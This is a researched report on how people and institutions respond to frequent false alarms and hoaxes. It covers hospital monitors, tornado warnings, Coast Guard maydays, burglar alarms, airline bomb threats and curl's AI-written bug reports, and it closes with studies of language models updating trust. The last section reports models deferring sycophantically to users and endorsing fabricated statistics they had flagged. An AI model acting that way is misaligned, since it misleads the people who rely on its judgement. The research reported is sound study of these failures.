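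A larger study at the same children's hospital filmed 11,745 alarms over 551 hours. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) explain in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* that the study stayed on a single unit to see whether the same nurses responded differently under different conditions. Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms*. The hospital infers that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Nurses were faster when they had only one patient, and they slowed a little with each hour of a shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that they were also faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention.

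The definition of an actionable alarm may explain some of the speed of the responses. An alarm counted as actionable if a clinician came and treated the patient, which is more likely if the clinician comes quickly. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting alarms that warranted treatment but that nobody witnessed.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied what nurses respond to. They filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours. Each critical alarm also went to a device that the nurse carried. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds after 26% of these alarms. Several things affected the response:

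- The odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low blood oxygen, but only 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm.
- Each extra 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds by 15%.
- Nurses responded faster to infants in unstable condition and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses.

These nurses used the type of alarm, its length and the infant's condition as evidence, whereas someone who matched probabilities would have answered a random quarter of the alarms. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted only 10 seconds, so many ended before a nurse could have reached the room. Waiting to see whether an alarm stops takes little effort, but it has risks here. In very premature infants, other researchers have linked low-oxygen episodes longer than a minute to death and disability by 18 months.

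Joshi and colleagues also surveyed 56 nurses on the unit. Most considered the critical alarms clinically relevant, and the nurses did not feel they received too many alarms to handle. But only 23% said they went to the room immediately. The nurses first looked at their devices and considered what they knew about the infant, so a low rate of immediate response can occur even when nurses have a high opinion of the alarms.

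When staff get busier, they seem to keep confirming the most serious alarms quickly. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Confirmation slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, but for about every 5 when it was low-severity. Confirming an alarm doesn't mean that anyone examined the patient, so these times are weaker evidence about care than the video studies.

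### What nurses say about alarms

Nurses report a much bigger problem in surveys than the recordings show. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies of 389 nurses, who found alarms too frequent and disruptive and therefore trusted the alarm systems less. In one of the surveys, 81% of nurses blamed alarm fatigue on the number of false alarms, and 93% thought the fatigue may cause staff to silence or ignore alarms.

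Later work has presented this last figure, which recorded opinions about what could happen, as a report of what did happen. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 review for the claim that 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue "led to silencing or ignoring alarms". The surveys are good evidence that alarms tire and frustrate nurses, but weak evidence about how nurses respond to the next alarm. Most of them don't distinguish alarms that nurses disbelieved from alarms they had no time to answer.

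### Deaths after missed alarms

Lewandowska and colleagues note that between January 2009 and June 2012, US records listed 98 adverse events after a wrong or delayed reaction to an alarm, and that 80 of the patients died. These records show that missed alarms can kill, but not how often they do. Hospitals report most of these events voluntarily, and nobody files a report when an ignored alarm turns out to be harmless. Paine and colleagues warn that the case for treating alarms as a national priority depends largely on anecdotes, databases of reported events, and small studies.

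The causes also vary. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on, and another who died of low oxygen while the monitor was off. Staff had no alarm to disbelieve in either case, although earlier nuisance alarms may have led someone to turn the equipment off. A third patient died after staff did not respond to low-heart-rate alarms. The nurses didn't recall hearing them, which federal investigators took as a sign of alarm fatigue. But a nurse who never notices an alarm hasn't judged it to be false, so even this death is not clearly a cry-wolf effect.

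### Trials that cut the number of alarms

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce alarms. The main results they list are alarm counts and patient safety rather than response times, so these results don't show whether people respond faster when there are fewer false alarms. In one randomized trial, lowering the oxygen level that triggered an alarm from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but it also raised the share of patients whose oxygen stayed low for more than a minute from 2% to 6%. Disposable wires for heart monitors, which fail less often, removed a source of error instead of just moving the threshold. They reduced technical alarms by 29% with no reported harm.

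Yousefinya and colleagues measured nurses' responses to alarms in an intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after training the nurses to manage alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%. The number they answered hardly changed, from 299 to 324. If they had still answered 299 after the training, the share would have risen to 57% because there were only 522 alarms in total. Most of the improvement could therefore reflect fewer alarms rather than a recovery of trust. The study had no comparison unit, and true alarms nearly doubled, so the patients or the observers' judgements may also have changed.

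*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes a better-controlled test in a simulated ward. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants answered alarms while making calls and entering test results. Half got 18 alarms, and the other half got 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The response rate was 69% in the group with 18 alarms and 87% in the group with 11, and the group with 18 reported a higher workload.

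However, the group with 18 alarms dealt with more in total, about 12 (69%) compared with about 10 (87%) in the group with 11. Both lists contained the same eight actionable alarms, but the overall rates don't show which group missed more of them. Removing seven alarms also raised the actionable share from 44% to 73%. Disbelief and overload would both have fallen, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

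### Tornado warnings

The public gets far fewer warnings than nurses do, so overload is less likely to explain why people ignore them. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area before the warning expired. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used local differences in this share in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), a statistical analysis of tornado deaths and injuries since 1986. Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal.

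Survey results are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, asked people in the southeastern United States about tornado warnings. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people's impressions did not follow the actual ratio, but in their survey people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

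Lim and colleagues also report that people were more likely to take shelter if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought warnings were more accurate. These two beliefs ought to have opposite effects. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather give higher estimates of both and also take shelter more often.

The disagreement may arise partly because a change in behaviour too small for a survey to detect can have a large effect on deaths. Suppose that 90% of people take shelter and that all the deaths are among the other 10%. If false alarms reduce sheltering to 88%, deaths rise by 20%. A survey would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Unlike death counts, surveys also depend on what people remember or say they would do.

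But the casualty figures, unlike the surveys, may partly reflect other differences between places. Forecasters may raise more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to see coming, and such tornadoes could be deadlier for other reasons, such as striking at night. A statistical model can adjust only for differences that someone has measured. It is also unclear how false alarms would reduce sheltering if people don't know how common false alarms are. People might react to a recent false alarm without forming a view of the general rate, or copy neighbours who have stopped going to the basement.

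Forecasters have since accepted missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover in order to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that their skill had not changed but that they required stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Simmons defended the reduction in false alarms because a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average false-alarm rate.

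### Air traffic control

In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts about converging aircraft from US control centres, using records of the aircraft's paths and the controllers' actions. They judged 45% of the alerts to be false, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%. If controllers lose trust in a system that is often wrong, those at the centres with the highest rates should have ignored more true alerts or reacted to them later.

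Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the same traffic on their screens, so they could check an alert at a glance. This fits the experiments in which Manzey and colleagues let students check the evidence behind an alarm.

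A 45% false-alarm rate is low compared with a hospital's, and controllers might behave differently if 99% of alerts were false. The study also compared centres that differ in traffic and staffing. Even so, it shows that a simple response rate can be misleading. An observer who counted only unanswered alerts would have concluded that false alarms were making the controllers careless.

### Security analysts

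Analysts in security operations centres review alerts from intrusion detectors and similar tools, and some companies now have AI agents sort the alerts first. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for a 2022 study with "99% False Positives" in its title. The figure reflects how analysts described their work and is not a measured error rate.

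Most of these false positives turned out in the interviews to be what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour was legitimate. For example, a detector might report a scan of the company's network for weaknesses when the company's own security team is running the scan. The analyst can close such an alert even though it is true. Analysts therefore did not think the detector had made an error, even when they counted the alert as a false positive. The interviewees described tedious checking that can lead to burnout and desensitisation, but the study didn't measure whether they missed real attacks as a result.

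The clinic's agent needs the same distinction in its records. Suppose a patient's monitor sends 40 accurate reports of a fast heartbeat, each just after the patient has climbed the stairs. If the agent records them as 40 false reports, it will conclude that the monitor is unreliable and may dismiss a fast heartbeat reported while the patient is asleep. It should instead record that the monitor is accurate but its reports rarely need action. One piece of context, such as whether the patient is moving, could then change the agent's decision.

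### Field results against laboratory results

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence than field studies that false alarms can cause slower responses, because the experimenters set the false-alarm rates. Field studies are open to confounding, in which something else causes both the false alarms and the slow responses. For example, a very ill patient sets off more alarms and also keeps the nurse busy. Selection is also a problem. Bonafide and colleagues deliberately approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and filmed only on weekdays. The larger study at the same hospital needed a parent at the bedside to give consent, but nurses there responded more slowly when family members were present. Nurses who can't bear constant alarms may also leave the job before they can be studied.

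These biases don't all skew the results in the same direction, so they can't explain the difference between the field evidence and the evidence from students. People in the field usually know more than the students did. A nurse knows the patient and a controller can see the aircraft, so they can ignore most false alarms without ignoring the true ones. The field evidence for slower responses is strongest where people have many alarms and other work to do. The evidence that disbelief is a separate cause is much weaker. Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that the total number of alarms had an effect but the number of false ones did not, and the tornado studies have conflicting results.

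Unlike a hospital, an AI agent's operator can experimentally vary the share of genuine messages and the total number of messages separately. To test for disbelief, the operator could give the agent 1,000 messages at a time and change only how many are genuine, say from 5 to 50. To test for overload, the operator could keep the genuine share at 0.5% and raise the total from 1,000 to 10,000. In both tests, the agent's response to genuine messages with equally strong evidence matters more than its response to all messages. In the test for disbelief, the operator should also compare any drop in response when fewer messages are genuine with the drop that Bayes' rule predicts.

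## Hoaxes in emergency services and other public channels

Few false alarms in hospitals and control rooms come from people lying, but coast guards, police forces, airlines and software projects also get requests from hoaxers and from people who haven't bothered to check whether their report is true. These organisations can't safely stop listening, so each has had to decide how much to do about a request it doubts.

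### Distress calls at sea

On March 25, 1990, two US Coast Guard stations in Massachusetts heard a mayday through heavy static. It came from the Sol e Mar, a fishing boat with 19-year-old Billy Hokanson and his father on board. Both stations called back and got no answer. About a minute later, a laughing voice said "SOS, I'm sinking" on the same channel. The stations assumed the two calls were related and dismissed both as hoaxes. Five days later the family reported the men overdue, and nobody ever found their bodies. According to the Coast Guard's account in The Maritime Executive's *USCG* (2018), no hoax caller had affected its response before.

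This mistake didn't require a long run of earlier fakes. The stations wrongly assumed that two calls came from the same sender, so the laughter in the second call discredited the first. Nobody answered when the stations called back, but this didn't show whether the first call was real, because a sinking crew may be unable to answer and a hoaxer may choose not to. An agent that keeps a record for each sender can make the same mistake if it assigns a message to the wrong sender.

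Repeated false alarms seem to have mattered more at Seton Hall University in New Jersey. Many students had got used to frequent false fire alarms, or ignored them, before a dormitory fire killed three students in January 2000. Such cases are hard to count because an organisation that dismisses a genuine request may never learn of its mistake.

After the Sol e Mar, the Coast Guard changed how it handles possible hoaxes. Its officers now assume that a mayday means someone's life is in danger, and the service responds to every distress call, according to Michigan Public (2017). It typically sends a boat first, at $4,500 an hour, and often a helicopter, which can cost $16,000 an hour. At those rates, three hours with one of each costs $61,500. If searching in response to a genuine call saves a life valued at $10 million, the action threshold is about a 0.6% chance that the call is genuine. BoatUS's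 *Hoax Mayday Calls To The Coast Guard* reports more than 25,000 distress calls a year, the vast majority of them genuine, so the probability that a typical call is genuine is far above the threshold.

Deliberate hoaxes make up a small part of false distress calls. Michigan Public reported more than 160 "phony" calls on the Great Lakes in the first half of 2017. But the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard raises awareness of hoaxes amid false distress calls* (2026) reports 156 false calls in the same region between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, of which only three were confirmed hoaxes. False calls can also come from misunderstandings, accidental transmissions and outdated information. Some hoaxes surely go unconfirmed, but an officer who assumed all 156 callers were lying would probably be wrong about most of them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Increase in false distress, growing concern* lists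 a phone number that people can call to cancel a search after an honest mistake.

Hoaxers face up to ten years in prison and a bill for the search. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that in 2015 a court sentenced a man in Maine to a year in prison and ordered him to pay $15,000. That payment is less than the cost of flying a helicopter for one hour. Punishment also depends on finding the hoaxer, and nobody identified the laughing caller of 1990.

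### Burglar alarms

Nearly all burglar alarms are false, so police who respond to every one waste most of that effort. In Salt Lake City, more than 99% were false in the years before 2001. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) describes average waits of up to 40 minutes and growing complacency among officers. Owners got four free police visits and then paid $100 for each further false alarm.

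Since December 2000, the city has used verified response, which means that police attend a burglar alarm only after a witness has confirmed signs of a break-in. The witness is usually a private guard, who typically charges $35 a visit. If the guard finds such signs, the police treat the call as top priority instead of low priority. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, collected the city's figures:

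| Year | Police responses to alarms | Valid alarms | Response time, most urgent calls | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 9 min 2 s | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 12 min 4 s | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 11 min 12 s | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 5 min 32 s | 2,512 |
| 2003 | 658 | 8 | 4 min 5 s | 2,350 |

Police visits fell by 90% in the first year, which freed 8,482 officer hours, according to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*. The effect on other emergencies is less certain. Response times for urgent calls improved by less than a minute in 2001, and the large improvement came a year later. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adjust its plans. They also note that the number of patrol officers fell, which should have slowed responses, but the region was widening its freeways at the same time.

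Blackstone and colleagues compared burglaries in Salt Lake City with those in a weighted mix of similar cities that had not adopted verified response. The policy was associated with 26% fewer burglaries. They don't claim the policy caused the difference, and the number of burglaries rose in the first two years.

Police in Salt Lake City still respond without waiting for a witness when someone sets off a panic, robbery or duress alarm by hand. These alarms account for most of the remaining alarm calls, and about 99% of them are false too. In 2001, 5 of 898 alarms were valid, or 0.56%, almost exactly the imaginary clinic's base rate. The city therefore has similarly little reason to believe either kind of alarm, but it treats them differently. Someone pressing a panic button may be in danger, whereas a motion sensor in an empty shop usually protects only property.

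Other cities that adopted verified response had mixed results. Among the eight that Blackstone and colleagues list, false alarms fell by 89% to 97% in Salt Lake City, Burien and Milwaukee, but by only 7% in Broomfield and 8% in Aurora, both in Colorado. A senior police official in Broomfield said the city rarely imposed fines and let officers attend alarms at quiet times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, describes a reduction of about 90% as typical, but only three of these eight cities came close.

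Los Angeles considered verified response but chose to penalize repeated false alarms. Alarm calls fell by 21%, but 96% of those that police attended were still false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*. Fines encourage owners to fix their alarms without giving the dispatcher any new evidence about the next call. Montgomery County in Maryland cut false alarms by 60% by combining fines with registration and stricter vetting by alarm companies, according to the Office of Justice Programs. Seattle had a similar fall with similar measures, but it still received about 13,000 burglar-alarm calls in 2023, and Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* links fewer than 4% of them to a confirmed crime. Since October 2024 the city has required supporting evidence such as audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness.

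Verified response moves the cost from taxpayers to alarm owners. Salt Lake City's police estimate this cost at as little as $5 a month for most people. The trade magazine SDM (2025) calls the policy unpopular and deeply flawed, though alarm companies have an interest in free police visits. Comparing five-year averages before and after the change, Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62%. People who live too far from a guard or can't pay for one are most at risk.

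### Bomb threats to Indian airlines

Indian authorities recorded four bomb threats to airlines in 2020 and 728 in 2024, according to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Aviation security agencies, which apparently also counted threats to airports, put the 2024 total at 1,019. More than 500 threats arrived in the last two weeks of October, mostly through social media. None of the 999 threats up to November 14 was real, according to the deputy aviation minister, quoted in Aviación al Día (2024).

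Before the wave, a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee had to meet at a designated airport for each threat. Members from the police, the security services, the airport and the airline judged whether the threat was "specific", meaning serious, or "non-specific", meaning a probable hoax. The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) reports that the agencies judged 86% of the threats in 2024 non-specific and 8% specific, and that no committee met for the other 6%. So they judged about 82 threats serious enough to act on, and nearly all of those, if not all, were also false.

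Guidelines dated October 19, 2024 kept the committee but changed how it works. According to Kumar (2024), in *Bomb Threat Assessment Committee set up*, members now establish who made the threat, whether that person belongs to a terrorist group, their motive, and how specific the threat is. Members can also meet by video link. The government told the Parliament of India that these changes had made the committee respond faster.

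The Week's *BTAC protocols tweaked in wake of hoax bomb flurry to airlines* (2024) reports that two days after the new guidelines, committees at seven airports considered threats to 30 flights on three airlines and judged them all non-specific, partly because a single account on X had posted them. This reasoning is good because planting 30 bombs is much harder than planting one, so each extra claim makes the others less believable. But an attacker who knew the rule could hide one real threat among 29 false ones. Specific details can also mislead, since anyone can look up a flight number. They are weak evidence unless they include something that only a person with access to the aircraft would know.

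The record contains no real bombs, so nobody can measure how many the new indicators would miss. An agent with such a record has to take its base rate from a longer history or from other countries.

The authorities still take threats seriously. In November 2026 someone left a hijack threat in the lavatory of an Air India plane in Kolkata, and The New Indian Express' *Hijack threat to Kolkata-Mumbai Air India flight turns out to be hoax* (2026) reports a seven-hour delay. A note on board is better evidence than a post on X because its writer has been inside the aircraft. Such delays harm airlines and passengers, but most hoaxers go unpunished, since police arrested only 13 people over the hoaxes of 2024.

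### Forged emergency requests for data

Technology companies receive emergency data requests, in which police ask for a user's details without a court order because someone's life may be in danger. Criminals have forged such requests, sometimes sending them from hacked police email accounts. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who sent forged requests in 2021.

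When a company receives an emergency request for user data, the sender's authority matters as much as the emergency. A forger can describe a kidnapping that would justify disclosure if it were real, and a correct police email address is poor evidence if hackers control the account. An out-of-band check, such as calling the police station's published number, tests the sender's identity directly and may take only minutes. Refusing all emergency requests would protect users from forgers, but the company might withhold a phone location that would save someone. The company also can't learn much about how often requests are forged by counting past forgeries, because successful ones look like real requests.

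### Worthless reports to curl, and then good ones

Curl is a free data-transfer tool that much of the internet's infrastructure depends on. Its volunteer and professional maintainers receive reports of security flaws, and for years the project paid rewards for real ones. In 2025 it began to receive many reports that people had produced with AI and not checked. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece, so one worthless report could use up to 12 hours of work.

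In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which described a vulnerability, according to ITPro. Curl ended its rewards on February 1 and temporarily left HackerOne, the platform it used for reports. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that fewer reports were arriving but some were still worthless. By late April, the worthless reports had practically stopped. But Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that the number of reports had doubled from its 2025 level and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

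When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "the tooling changed". Maintainers of about 30 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend in an informal poll. Ending rewards at curl may have discouraged some careless senders, but it can't explain better reports across all these projects.

An agent that had learned from the reports curl received in 2025 would probably have treated signs of AI writing as strong evidence that a report was worthless. Within months that would have been a serious mistake, because by late 2026 every report curl received involved AI to some extent, and the signs no longer distinguished good reports from bad ones. Some readers urge the project to ignore AI-written reports, but Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* responds that doing so would leave curl's users vulnerable.

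Better reports increased the maintainers' workload. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's estimate in May of more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At a 15% confirmation rate, that is about one real vulnerability a week. The maintainers believed the reports and still couldn't keep up, so the overload was not due to a cry-wolf effect.

Curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Customers with paid support contracts kept their access, but no company bought a contract to get around the pause. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) answered the question of what would happen in an emergency: "Then we get to read about it in August." Only one person seems to have emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

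A quiet July is weak evidence that the pause was safe. Curl has published only three high-severity flaws since the start of 2021, or about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of one in any given month is roughly 4%, although it was probably higher in 2026 because so many people were searching. The third flaw, reported on September 15, could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine in rare conditions. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and released a fix on October 14, two weeks earlier than planned. If the same report had arrived on July 1, it would have waited 33 days before anyone read it, which is longer than the repair took.

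Since October 26, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public and kept only serious ones private. More than 90% of reports in recent years turned out to be minor. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help with the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users get a fix.

The high-severity flaw came from a researcher at Anthropic using the company's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. In November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in the other four. Only 11% were confirmed vulnerabilities, so a rating based on that share alone would have placed the scanner below the average sender. A sender's record also needs to include the value of its best reports.

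### Floods of genuine requests

AI also makes it easier to write to a government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), published in August by the research organisation GovAI, defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. Most of the senders it describes act in good faith, unlike the hoaxers who flood a channel to wear it down.

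One study used language models to search for examples across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. The search narrowed 2,288 candidate services to 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, and a person reviewed every case. In 87% of them, the main cause was AI-written text that people then submitted themselves. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

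The study is good evidence that officials in many places believe AI is adding to their work, since they made the connection in 58 of the 84 cases. It is much weaker evidence of how much work AI has added. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many independent mistakes about the cause, but officials read the same news, so their mistakes might not be independent. The study makes no causal claim and does not estimate how common flooding is.

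Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases. In 14 cases they made requests harder to send. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges. Schmitz and colleagues warn that they also deter poorer people and those with weak digital skills, and may not stop a determined attacker. Fees also do little about very long submissions. These warnings rest on earlier research, because the study didn't measure what happened to genuine applicants.

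The imaginary clinic's small fee has the same problem, since even the bystander in the car park would have to pay it. Schmitz and colleagues prefer to prepare services in advance, for example with digital identity checks that let an office limit requests per person. But such checks would exclude people who have no digital identity or need to report anonymously.

### Who bears the cost

The five main responses put the cost on different people.

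| Response | Example | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, at a lower level if possible | Coast Guard sends a boat first; Indian committees meet by video | Taxpayers, and people whose emergencies have to wait | Each reply still uses scarce staff |
| Require corroboration | Salt Lake City's witnesses | Alarm owners, and victims who can't supply evidence | Delay |
| Make sending costly | Alarm fines, fees for information requests | All senders, above all the poorest | Adds no evidence about a particular request |
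| Punish afterwards | Prison for hoax maydays | Hoaxers if police find them, otherwise the public | Anonymous senders escape |
| Open a route for known senders | Curl's paid support contracts | Strangers, and people who can't pay | Thieves can take over a trusted account |

Corroboration has the best record in these cases, but Salt Lake City combined it with fines that rose from $50 for the first false police visit to $400 for the fifth, and with an exemption for panic alarms. The figures don't show how much each of the three measures contributed, and Broomfield's small improvement suggests that verified response without fines may achieve little.

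An exemption for the most dangerous emergencies also gives senders a reason to mislabel their requests. An alarm company could get the police to come at once by reporting an ordinary burglar alarm as a duress alarm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing therefore recommends forbidding this and charging for false panic alarms. The clinic would face the same problem if it exempted reports of a collapse from its usual checks.

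## Tests of how language models update trust

Curl's maintainers saw AI-written reports go from mostly worthless to useful within months and changed how they handled them. An agent reading the same reports would have to start from a base rate, adjust it as results came in, and decide which reports were worth checking. Researchers have tested language models on each of these steps, usually one at a time.

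### Base rates and new evidence

In 2024, GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, according to research cited in *CogBias* (2026). *CogBias* also cites work that found both people and models neglect base rates less when a problem gives counts. So it might be better for the clinic to tell its agent "5 in 1,000" than "0.5%".

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, got better results from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. They described a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Each model also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what its second answer should have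 been. Both models came close to that answer, about as close as people do.

They did so by applying a rigid rule. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so learning that someone performs surgery rules out that they are a nurse, whatever the base rate. The rule causes little error with surgery, but it would cause a large one at the clinic. A model that assumed fake messages never name a patient with an appointment would be certain that any message with a matching name was genuine, when the true probability is about 17%.

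The "hypocrisy" in the title comes from a second task. The models read about a person who said that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this person as unfair and unintelligent, more harshly than people did, although the models had just used base rates themselves in a similar problem about pilots. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks, because if no nurse performs surgery, as the models nearly always said in the first task, then both the man and the woman must be doctors and the person is wrong.

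### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

An agent usually has to learn the base rate of genuine messages as they arrive. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning in seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 coin flips and, after each one, gave the probability that the next would be heads. The correct answer is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2). The same formula estimates the share of genuine messages if the agent starts by treating every possible share as equally likely.

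All the models tended to move in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently overshot, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 when the correct answer was far from both. The coins came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, so the test didn't cover rates as low as 0.5%. Overshooting could matter more there, because an agent that put the clinic's rate at 0.05% instead of 0.5% would be off by less than half a percentage point but would fall below the 0.2% action threshold.

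A second task measured how well models learned about a source separately from how well they used what they learned. The model saw a user's film ratings, worked out which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored the answers by their distance from the Bayesian ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for the worst possible. Between the smallest Llama model and the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. Some distance was unavoidable because the models had less information than the Bayesian calculation, but that doesn't explain why the predictions got worse as the models got better at identifying the user's type.

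One way to avoid these errors is to keep the count outside the model. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes an agent with a Bayesian record of how reliable each adviser has been in different contexts. The agent uses the record to decide how much weight to give an adviser and whether to ask for advice. The agent remained robust as the advice became more misleading, and it could learn from sparse feedback. But the record depends on verified outcomes, which the clinic has only for messages that someone followed up.

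### Sources with a stated record

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. When the prompt gave the percentage of earlier questions that the source of the claim had got right, the models adopted its answer more often as the percentage rose. The models also followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than they followed the user.

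The models that best resisted unsupported claims also resisted good corrections. In a test where half the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. For both models, the trustworthy source was only about 1.3 times as persuasive as the user.

Telling a model not to defer to the user also made it less likely to follow reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in two small open models. When they set 1,000 of the models' billions of weights to zero, choosing those weights only to reduce deference to users, the models also accepted correct information from other sources less often. An operator who tells an agent to be sceptical after a month of fake messages could therefore make it less responsive to genuine ones too, even when they are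 well supported.

Some deference to users is reasonable, because a person's opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) isolates the unreasonable part by comparing how far a model moves towards a view when the user holds it with how far it moves when an unnamed third party does. Several models moved further when the user held the view. This extra movement usually increased errors in models that already overreacted to evidence, but it could reduce errors in models that reacted too little.

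A model can also notice that a source is unreliable and still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably detected fabricated statistics shown alone, but treated them as valid when combining several sources that disagreed. They sometimes endorsed the source even after flagging the fabrication in their reasoning. The clinic could reduce this risk by having its agent judge each message separately before comparing it with others.

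In these experiments, the model reads a description of a source's reliability instead of discovering it for itself. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which compares how models respond to human experts and to other models, reports the same limitation in its own tests.

### Paying to check a partner

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, let models learn about a partner from experience and measured their trust by what they paid to check its work. Four agents play a series of games in which they must escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent can solve one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

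- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a complete password.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it right or wrong in chosen games. The others can only infer its mistakes from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death.

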